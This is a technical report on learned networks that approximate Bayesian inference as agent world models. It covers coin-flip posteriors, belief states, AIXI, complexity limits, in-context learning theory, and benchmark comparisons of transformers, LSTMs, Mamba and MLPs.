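# Can learned models that approximate Bayesian inference serve as world models for agents, and what limits their accuracy?

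## What is a Bayesian world model, and why must it be approximated?

A Bayesian world model predicts the effects of an agent's actions on its environment, represents uncertainty as probabilities, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. An agent here is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. The idea combines a statistical rule for learning from evidence with the practice of trying out actions in a simulation before taking them in the world, which comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act from rewards).

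Exact Bayesian calculation is feasible only for small or specially structured problems. In some settings, neural networks trained to predict sequences can approximate it without having Bayes' rule programmed into them. Whether the approximation is accurate enough for an agent to plan with depends on what the exact calculation would be.

### Bayes' rule and a coin with two possible biases

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. Each hypothesis h also gives the data D a probability, P(D | h), known as the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

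P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over all hypotheses h′, and the result is the posterior. To forecast the next observation x, the forecaster averages the forecasts from every hypothesis, weighted by posterior probability. This average, Σ P(x | h, D) P(h | D), is the posterior predictive.

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. The bias is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects what the forecaster observes. Three flips come up heads, heads, tails. This sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the bias is 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is 0.2. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that the bias is 0.8 is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The forecast probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

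| Flips so far | Posterior for bias 0.8 | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The forecast probability of heads is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 4^(tails − heads)), which depends only on the difference between the two counts.

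The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecast of 0.68 costs 0.556 bits if heads comes up and 1.644 bits if tails does, and its expected cost by the forecaster's own lights is 0.904 bits. No other forecast has a lower expected cost. Someone who settles on the more probable hypothesis and forecasts 0.8 expects to pay 0.962 bits. The difference, 0.058 bits, is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) between the two forecasts, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a distribution q when p is true:

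KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

A model's gap to Bayes is its expected log loss minus that of the exact Bayesian forecaster with the same prior. It equals this divergence averaged over all the sequences that the prior makes possible, so a model can be close to Bayes on one sequence and still have an infinite gap. For example, someone who uses the fraction of heads so far as the forecast will give heads a probability of 2/3 after heads, heads, tails, and their expected loss will exceed the Bayesian's by less than a thousandth of a bit. After three heads in a row, the same person forecasts heads with certainty, while the Bayesian forecast is 0.79, and the person's expected loss becomes infinite. The Bayesian is also best only on average over the prior. If the coin's bias is 0.8, the expected loss on the fourth flip is 0.722 bits for the person who jumped to 0.8 and 0.774 bits for the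 Bayesian.

### World models and belief states

A world model has to account for actions, whereas the forecaster of coin flips only observes. Beyond that, usage varies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines one as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. It separates world models from other predictors by three properties: the predictions depend on the agent's actions, the model can run forward for many steps on its own output, and something downstream uses the results to make decisions.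 This report uses that functional definition because it covers language models as well as simulators of physical scenes.

The standard formal setting is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in a state s that the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′), along with a reward. A single observation rarely settles what the state is, so the agent needs a belief state b, the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything it has seen and done so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

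b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over s gives the probability of each next state s′, given the old belief and the action. The likelihood O(o | s′) then weights each state by how probable it makes the observation, as in the coin example. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new belief sum to one. A belief state is thus a posterior over a latent variable that can change, including through the agent's actions.

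Suppose an agent holds one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and initially considers each equally likely. It can flip the coin in its hand, or swap it for the other and flip that. After the first coin lands heads, heads, tails, the agent's belief that it holds the 0.8 coin is 0.8. If it then swaps, that belief drops to 0.2 before the next flip, and its forecast of heads drops from 0.68 to 0.32. If the flip comes up heads, the weights for the two coins are equal, 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, so the belief becomes exactly 0.5. A forecaster that ignored the swap would treat the head as further evidence for the 0.8 coin and arrive at 0.941.

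A planner is a procedure that searches over actions using the model's predictions. For each candidate action, it needs the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history. To look further ahead, it feeds the model's predictions back in as if they had happened and repeats the process. One such simulated future is called a rollout. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. If each head earns a reward of 1, a planner with one flip left compares expected returns of 0.68 and 0.32 and keeps the coin.

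These demands differ from those of forecasting. A planner needs predictions about actions that the agent has not taken and may never take, but log loss on a record of past behaviour scores only the predictions for actions in that record. The demands are lighter in another respect, because the model can leave out any detail of the world that does not matter for prediction and control, as Zidan and colleagues stress.

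### The ideal: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Two coins make a short list of hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, from the 1960s, was to put every computer program on the list. Feed a universal computer with random bits, as if from a fair coin, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with the string x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write this prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

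where |p| is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple explanations start with an advantage, though none that can compute the data has weight zero. The resulting forecasts are remarkably good in theory. If the data come from some computable process, and a predictor who knew that process would make E errors, Solomonoff's forecaster makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E.

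Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents. His AIXI holds a mixture ξ over environments ν in place of programs that print strings:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(percepts | actions)

Here a percept is an observation together with a reward, and w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν. AIXI chooses actions by expectimax search, which alternates between taking the best action and averaging over the possible next percepts until the end of the horizon. Both learning and planning are exact, so AIXI is a natural benchmark for Bayesian agents with world models.

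The ideal Bayesian agent is an imperfect standard. It generally does well only if the true environment is among its hypotheses; when it isn't, the agent's model is misspecified. Leike and Hutter call this assumption weak for AIXI because its class of environments is so large. But the class holds only environments that are "lower semicomputable", meaning that a program can approach their probabilities from below, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the AIXI agent itself does not meet this condition. A world that contains a second AIXI may therefore lie outside the first one's hypotheses. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer, and a bad enough prior can lock the agent into almost any behaviour. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, restates a theorem that for any computable policy there is a universal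 mixture that makes the policy's action the uniquely best one at every history it leads to, as long as the policy's expected value stays above some small threshold.

No machine can run AIXI exactly, because it relies on Solomonoff's prior, which is incomputable. The prior's forecasts are still what Leike and Hutter call limit computable: an algorithm can produce answers that approach the right value the longer it runs, but without showing how close they are. AIXI as usually defined is not even limit computable. One reason is that it must break ties, and no algorithm can reliably establish that two actions are equally good. An agent that only needs to come within some small ε of the best value avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable version by also modifying the definition of value. AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but with no bound on the time it takes.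 Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already proposed a variant with limits on running time and program length.

### Hardness in finite models

Inference becomes computable once the model no longer has to consider "all programs", but it can still take too long. This problem is usually studied in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it, and inference means computing the probability of some variables given the values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. That class includes many scheduling and logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzles grow. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference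 in Bayesian Networks* that inference is this hard because a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle, so any method that solves all inference problems also solves all the puzzles.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag give an example of such an encoding in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Their puzzle has four variables, each of which takes the value a, b or c, and four constraints that list which pairs of values may occur together. In the network, the four variables are uniformly random. Each constraint has a node that is true exactly when the constraint holds, and a chain of "and" nodes combines these so that the last node is true only if all four constraints hold. The probability that the last node is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here, 3 of the 81 combinations work, so the probability is 1/27. It is easy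 to check all 81, but a puzzle with a hundred variables would have 3^100 combinations, about 5 × 10^47, which is too many to check individually.

Even approximate Bayesian inference is hard in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* states their result precisely. Unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which few computer scientists believe), no polynomial-time method can guarantee a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. Always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so the result is about as strong as it could be. It holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three arrows into each variable. Under similar assumptions, the same limit applies to randomised methods.

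Evidence makes the probability of an event harder to estimate. Without evidence, one can run the network forward many times and count how often the event occurs, and the number of runs needed depends only on the desired accuracy. With evidence, the simplest method discards every run that doesn't match it. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.08 under the two-coin prior, so this method keeps about 8 runs in 100. No particular sequence of 100 flips has a probability much above one in ten billion, so the method would keep almost no runs.

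Planning adds to the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy takes polynomial time when the agent can see the state. When the agent sees the state only partially, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. They also showed that, most likely, no optimal policy for this problem can be implemented efficiently at decision time, even after unlimited computation in advance. Amortised inference relies on computation in advance, because it trains a network once so that it can then produce an approximate posterior or forecast in a single pass. However long the training lasts, a network that acts quickly cannot be expected to act optimally in every such problem.

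### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All of these theorems concern methods that must succeed on every instance, so particular instances can still be easy. For the coin, counting heads and tails gives the exact posterior after 100 flips or a million, even though the method of discarding runs fails completely. Planning in the two-coin game is also easy. With two actions and two outcomes per step, 20 steps allow 4^20 histories, roughly 1.1 trillion, but these lead to only a few dozen distinct beliefs, so a planner that merges equal beliefs has little to compute.

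Researchers have worked out some of the conditions that make inference in Bayesian networks easy. One is low treewidth, a measure of how nearly the network's graph resembles a tree. When treewidth is bounded, exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the network. Kwisthout and colleagues prove, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that a method for arbitrary networks needs bounded treewidth to be fast. They leave open whether particular classes of network have some other structure to exploit. Another condition is that no conditional probability is extreme. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, gave a fast randomised approximation for such networks. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard, because a logic puzzle needs variables that are nearly certain to be true or false.

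This second result may be of limited help to an agent. Kwisthout notes that it also requires a bound on the number of observed variables, but an agent's history grows with every step. Many of the worlds agents work in are also close to deterministic. For example, a key either fits a lock or does not, and a program with a missing bracket always fails to compile.

However, a planner doesn't need everything that these theorems show to be hard. It asks the model only some of the possible questions, and some questions are much easier than others. It may not need probabilities at all, since rollouts require only samples of what might happen next, and Huggins cites a result that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from but hard to compute. A planner can also benefit from a model that is usually right, even without a guarantee. Hardness results are therefore little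 help in predicting how accurate a trained network will be on the problems it is used for, so its accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

### Three claims that share the word "Bayesian"

Experiments on whether trained networks are Bayesian test different claims. One claim is that a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a sample from a posterior. Here the hypotheses are possible settings of the weights, the evidence is the training data, and the prior reflects the network's design and random starting point. Testing this claim requires training many networks and comparing the frequency of each kind of solution with its posterior probability, because a single trained network provides very little evidence.

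A second claim is that a trained network's forecasts match a posterior predictive during in-context learning, when the network adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The hypotheses are now about the process that produced this particular input. For example, if the claim holds, a network given heads, heads, tails will forecast heads at 0.68. The network could match this number without storing and reweighing hypotheses, because the formula based on the counts of heads and tails gives the same result. A match also doesn't require the first claim to be true, since a programmer could set the weights by hand. Conversely, a network whose weights were a posterior sample could forecast coins badly if its training data contained nothing like coin flips.

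The third claim is about the probabilities a language model states in words. To test it, we ask the model how probable the 0.8 coin is, before and after the flips, and check whether its answers fit together as Bayes' rule requires. This tests coherence, and a coherent model can still forecast poorly. For example, a model that starts at 0.01 for the 0.8 coin and moves to 0.039 after heads, heads, tails has updated correctly, but its answers imply a probability of only 0.22 that the next flip is heads. A model can also fail this test and pass the second, if it predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.68 but states a posterior of 0.6 when asked. The second claim is the relevant one for a planner that works by rollouts, because it uses the model's forecasts. The third matters more for an agent that reasons about its options in words and acts on the probabilities it has written down.

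## Why does training on prediction lead towards Bayesian inference?

Training on log loss pushes a network to give each outcome its probability given the input, as found in the training data. When every training sequence comes from a different, unknown source, that probability is the Bayesian posterior predictive. The network can therefore approach it without a programmed list of hypotheses, because the mix of sources in the training data acts as the prior.

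For the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, a training set can be built by choosing one of the two biases at random for each sequence, flipping that coin four times, and recording only the flips. Out of 100,000 sequences, about 8,000 begin with heads, heads, tails. Roughly 6,400 of these come from the 0.8 coin and 1,600 from the 0.2 coin, so the 0.8 coin's share is 80%, which matches its posterior probability. Heads comes next in about 6,400 × 0.8 + 1,600 × 0.2 = 5,440 of the 8,000 sequences, or 68%. A network that learns this frequency has learned the Bayesian forecast. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, which turns a hard inference problem into ordinary curve fitting.

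### The log-loss theorem

Suppose that each training sequence starts with a fresh draw of a latent variable h from a prior P(h). The observations then follow P(x | h, D), where D is the history so far. The network sees the observations but never h. Among all the sequences that begin with D, a fraction P(h | D) come from source h, so the next observation follows the posterior predictive, p(x | D). If a forecaster uses some other distribution q, its expected log loss after D is

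−Σ p(x | D) log₂ q(x | D) = −Σ p(x | D) log₂ p(x | D) + Σ p(x | D) log₂ [p(x | D) / q(x | D)]

The first term on the right is the expected loss of the posterior predictive, p, and does not depend on q. The second term is KL(p ‖ q), which equals −Σ p log₂(q/p). Because the logarithm is concave, Σ p log₂(q/p) is at most log₂ Σ q, which is at most zero, so the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. The posterior predictive therefore has the lowest expected log loss, and any other forecaster's excess loss equals its KL divergence from the posterior predictive. Averaging this excess over histories gives the forecaster's gap to Bayes.

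Drawing a new h for each sequence is essential. If all the sequences came from the 0.8 coin, the best forecast would be 0.8 after every history, and the network would gain nothing by using the flips. Ortega and colleagues make the same point with an agent that learns only the solution to a maze if it trains on that maze alone, but learns a strategy for exploring new mazes if it trains on many.

The Bayesian forecaster's total loss is at most log₂[1/P(h)] bits more than that of someone who knows h, however long the sequence is. This is because the Bayesian forecaster gives each sequence at least P(h) times the probability that h gives it. With two equally probable coins, not knowing the bias adds at most one bit to the total loss.

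### What the proof assumes

The theorem identifies the forecast that minimises the loss, but a real network may not learn it. Training uses the average loss over a finite sample of sequences in place of the true expected loss, so the sample has to be large. The network also needs enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive and enough memory to hold the relevant facts about the past. Finally, the optimisation has to find weights that produce the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues state their result for the case where all these conditions hold, and don't address how good the approximation is when they don't.

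The distribution of tasks must also stay the same after training. The network's prior is the mixture of sources it trained on, and if that mixture contained only a few tasks, the network may do poorly on new ones. For networks that learn from examples in their input, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) also assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Most language models encode position, so reordering the examples can change their forecasts.

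A network can have a small average gap and still make large errors on rare histories. In the two-coin data, the history of five heads followed by five tails has a probability of about one in 9,500. A network that incurs one extra bit of loss after this history adds only about 0.0001 bits to its expected loss at that position. The loss does not constrain the network's predictions on histories that never occur in training, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalises. Ortega and colleagues note that this applies especially to sequences longer than those in training.

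### From meta-learning to prior-data fitted networks

The argument came into deep learning through meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In the memory-based version, a recurrent network reads a sequence one observation at a time and updates an internal memory while its weights stay fixed. Ortega and colleagues argue that the network learns to store a sufficient statistic in this memory, which is a summary of the past that preserves everything relevant to the prediction. For coin flips, the counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic. When the team trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten flips, its memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

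*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tests the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward. All fourteen tasks have known optimal solutions. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently early in training, then converged on nearly the same behaviour as the Bayesian solution.

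Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained network and the Bayesian agent. They trained a second network to translate the memory states of one into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states gave the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. For example, it may keep separate states for the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although their counts are the same. Matching states is also weak evidence by itself that a network has learned Bayesian inference, because on the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that translated well. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, so the history can be recovered from the state. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary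 Distributions* (2023) extends this line of work to sources whose statistics change abruptly.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the theorem into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. Their "prior-data fitted network" is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. To train it, they repeatedly draw a task from a chosen prior, generate a small dataset from the task, hide some of the answers, and train the network to predict them from the rest of the data. The user only needs to be able to sample from the prior. Given a real dataset, the trained network outputs a forecast in a single pass, so this is a form of amortised inference. They also removed the transformer's information about position, so the order of the examples cannot affect the forecast.

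They first tried the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which the exact forecast is known, and the network's curves were almost identical to the exact ones. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain, which rules out an exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, moved from forecasts to posteriors over the latent variables, and their samples were similar in quality to those from established methods. In other comparisons with exact answers, *Universal priors* (2026) finds a trained transformer close to the Bayesian estimator, and *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that the approximation gets harder as the problem gains dimensions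 and components.

### In-context learning as inference of a shared concept

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, even though their training data isn't separated into tasks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that ordinary documents serve as the tasks. A biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation throughout, so a model that infers what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better.

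The construction uses hidden Markov models, which have a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token (a word or other symbol) at each step. Each document has a latent concept θ, drawn from a prior, which sets the transition probabilities used to generate the whole document. A prompt consists of n independent examples, each k tokens long, all generated from one concept θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model has to complete "Marie Curie was".

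Such prompts are improbable under the training distribution, because biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. These jumps are misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues show when the useful evidence outweighs them. In the posterior predictive, each rival concept θ has a weight proportional to its prior times exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between θ and θ*. If rₙ settles at a negative value, the weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.5, for example, ten examples reduce it to less than 1% of its starting value. The condition for this is

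Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, for every θ other than θ*

The left side adds up how well each of the k tokens in an example distinguishes θ* from θ, and the right side bounds the error from unnatural starts and delimiters. The theorem states that if the condition holds, then as n grows, the most probable completion under the training distribution becomes the correct one and the error rate falls to the lowest possible. If some concepts are too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, the bound on the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, under further assumptions.

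This theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that θ* is among the training concepts. Xie and colleagues therefore tested transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained on about ten million tokens from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or random transitions, and when the prompts came from concepts outside the mixture.

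The experiment also illustrates that average loss can be a poor measure of accuracy on rare inputs. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and an LSTM had a loss of 1.35, but the transformer's accuracy on prompts was 85% and the LSTM's was 96%.

### How a transformer could count coin flips

A transformer processes all the positions in its input in parallel. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention moves information between positions by taking weighted averages, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. Feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) then transform the numbers at each position separately. This arrangement suits Bayesian inference when a few sums or averages are sufficient statistics.

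Laplace's add-one rule is a simple case. Suppose the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n flips, the posterior is proportional to bias^h × (1 − bias)^(n−h). The forecast probability that the next flip is heads is the posterior mean, (h + 1)/(n + 2). After heads, heads, tails, this is 3/5.

A transformer can compute this by spreading its attention equally over the n flips and a marker at the start of the sequence. One channel is 1 for each head and 0 elsewhere, so its average is a = h/(n + 1). Another is 1 only for the start marker, so its average is b = 1/(n + 1). A feed-forward layer then needs to compute (a + b)/(1 + b), which equals (h + 1)/(n + 2). The same two averages are enough for the two-coin prior, since the number of tails minus the number of heads is (1 − b − 2a)/b.

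| Flips so far | a | b | Forecast, any bias equally likely | Forecast, bias 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.765 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

In this design, attention gathers the evidence and the feed-forward layer applies the prior. If the input mixed flips from several labelled coins, attention could also select the relevant flips by giving weight only to those with the matching label. The design has trouble with long inputs, to a degree that depends on the prior. In 1,000 flips, getting 501 heads instead of 500 changes a by 0.001. Laplace's forecast also changes by 0.001, so a small error in a has little effect on it. But the two-coin forecast jumps from 0.5 to 0.765, and the feed-forward layer would need to be very precise to reproduce that jump.

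### Belief states inside trained networks

Counts are no longer enough once the hidden state changes over time. The forecaster then needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state and is updated with each token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for these belief states inside a transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the belief states reached after different sequences form an intricate fractal.

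Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief for each input, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training. The regression was not simply forcing the data into the expected shape, because the fit remained good when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and broke down when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

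Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token. This process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). For this process, the geometry appeared only when they combined the residual streams of all the layers. Keeping the belief states distinct is useful because states with the same next-token forecast can give different forecasts for later tokens. This result is encouraging for rollouts, which depend on the whole future and not only on the next step.

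The regression shows that the belief is present but not how the network computes it, and Shai and colleagues did not test for an updating mechanism. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the mechanism in a one-layer transformer. Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. They found that attention approximates the belief with a sum of separate corrections:

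P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

Each term is the change in belief that one token would justify by itself. A token's influence decays with distance because the hidden state may have changed since that token. In one of the processes studied, each step back multiplies the attention weight by 0.55.

Such a sum only roughly approximates Bayes' rule. In the two-coin example, one head raises the belief in the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding the same correction for a second head would give 1.1, which is not a valid probability; Bayes' rule gives 0.941. Piotrowski and colleagues found a corresponding distortion in the trained network. The points formed a different fractal from the true one after attention, and matched the belief states only after the feed-forward layer. Their equations also predicted the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds up,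 which is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a regression alone. But both studies used very small processes. In natural language, the possible beliefs would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent them only in compressed form.

### Gradient descent as a rival account

Another line of research explains in-context learning as an algorithm that fits a small model to the examples in the prompt. The algorithm usually proposed is gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. The network would make these adjustments in its activations, without changing its own weights.

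Linear regression shows how this could work. The examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with y = wx plus noise, and the task is to predict y for a new x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can compute exactly this sum. The product xᵢx measures how well an example matches the new input, and yᵢ is the information that attention passes along.

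A Bayesian forecaster can give the same answer. If w has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with mean zero and variance s², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the posterior mean of w is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/s²)

One gradient step with η = 1/(Σ xᵢ² + σ²/s²) gives the posterior mean exactly. With several input dimensions, one step comes close if there are many examples and the inputs vary equally in every direction. Otherwise it takes more steps, which converge to the posterior mean if the loss includes a suitable penalty for large weights. In these cases gradient descent is a way of computing the posterior mean, so Fan treats the two accounts as complementary. However, a Bayesian forecast also includes the remaining uncertainty about w, which a single fitted value leaves out.

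With a different prior, even the means differ. Suppose that w is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, the noise has variance 1, and the only example is x = 1, y = 3. The gradient step that suits a Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives w = 3/2, which is impossible under this prior. The posterior mean is 0.995, because the example makes +1 almost certain. Both calculations start from the sum Σ xᵢyᵢ but differ in what the network does with it next.

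*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) uses the prior to work out when a network benefits from several layers. In their account, attention pools a limited number of statistics from the examples at each layer, and the middle feed-forward layers use the results so far to choose what to gather next. The last feed-forward layer turns the accumulated summary, or "function vector", into a prediction. For a Gaussian prior, the results so far don't affect which statistics are most useful, so one layer of linear attention does as well as many layers with the same total communication. Depth helps when the prior is shaped like a tree and each measurement indicates which branch to examine next. A tree ten levels deep has 1,023 branching points, but following a single path takes ten measurements.

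Trained linear-attention networks matched these predictions. Raj and Reddy intervened on the intermediate summaries and found that the summaries controlled what later layers gathered. This is closer to a Bayesian search through hypotheses than to repeated steps of one fixed fitting rule. Other researchers had already found function vectors in the middle layers of large language models, but Raj and Reddy tested how the vectors arise only for regression in simplified networks.

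## How close do trained networks come when the exact answer is known?

In small tests where the exact Bayesian forecast is known, trained networks can come within about a hundredth of a bit of it per prediction. How close they come depends on the architecture, the number of layers, the amount of training and the length of the sequence.

A good test needs an exact forecast to compare with the network's, and too many possible data sources for the network to memorise. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built four such tests, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*.

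### Four tasks with exact answers

The first task uses bijections, or one-to-one pairings. Each sequence randomly pairs each input from 1 to 20 with a different output from 1 to 20, using a new pairing each time, and reveals the pairs one at a time. After three pairs, 17 outputs remain, so the exact forecast gives each a probability of 1/17. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible bijections, far too many to memorise.

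In the hidden Markov task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. The opening tokens encode the model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network only has to infer the hidden state. The exact calculation is the belief-state update for a POMDP without the actions. In a regression task, the network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights and predicts the output at a new point. In a recall task, the network sees 16 pairs of cues and targets, then sees some of the cues again and has to give their targets. The recall task involves no uncertainty, but it tests whether the network can find an earlier item.

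The main score in these tests is entropy error. The entropy of a forecast, −Σ p log₂ p, is its expected log loss if outcomes follow the forecast's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues take the absolute difference between the entropies of the network's forecast and the exact one, and average it over positions. A low score is weaker evidence of accuracy than a small gap to Bayes, because different forecasts can have the same entropy. In the two-coin game, for example, swapping coins changes the forecast of heads from 0.68 to 0.32, but both forecasts have an entropy of 0.904 bits, so a network that kept forecasting 0.68 after the swap would have no entropy error.

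For this reason, they also compared the full distributions. On the bijections, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.003 bits and a KL divergence of about 0.001 bits from the exact forecast. On regression, a smaller transformer had a divergence of 0.049 bits, against 0.32 bits for a plain feed-forward network. The figures for the hidden Markov task are inconsistent. The paper gives a divergence of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and a total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small allows a distance of at most 0.007, so at least one figure must be wrong.

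### Memory and architecture

Agarwal and colleagues compared four kinds of network. The transformer uses attention to access any earlier position directly. The LSTM and Mamba (a more recent design called a state-space model) compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The MLP, a plain feed-forward network, receives all the earlier tokens at once, without attention or a running memory.

| Network | Bijections: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov: entropy error (bits) | Recall: correct answers |
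|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

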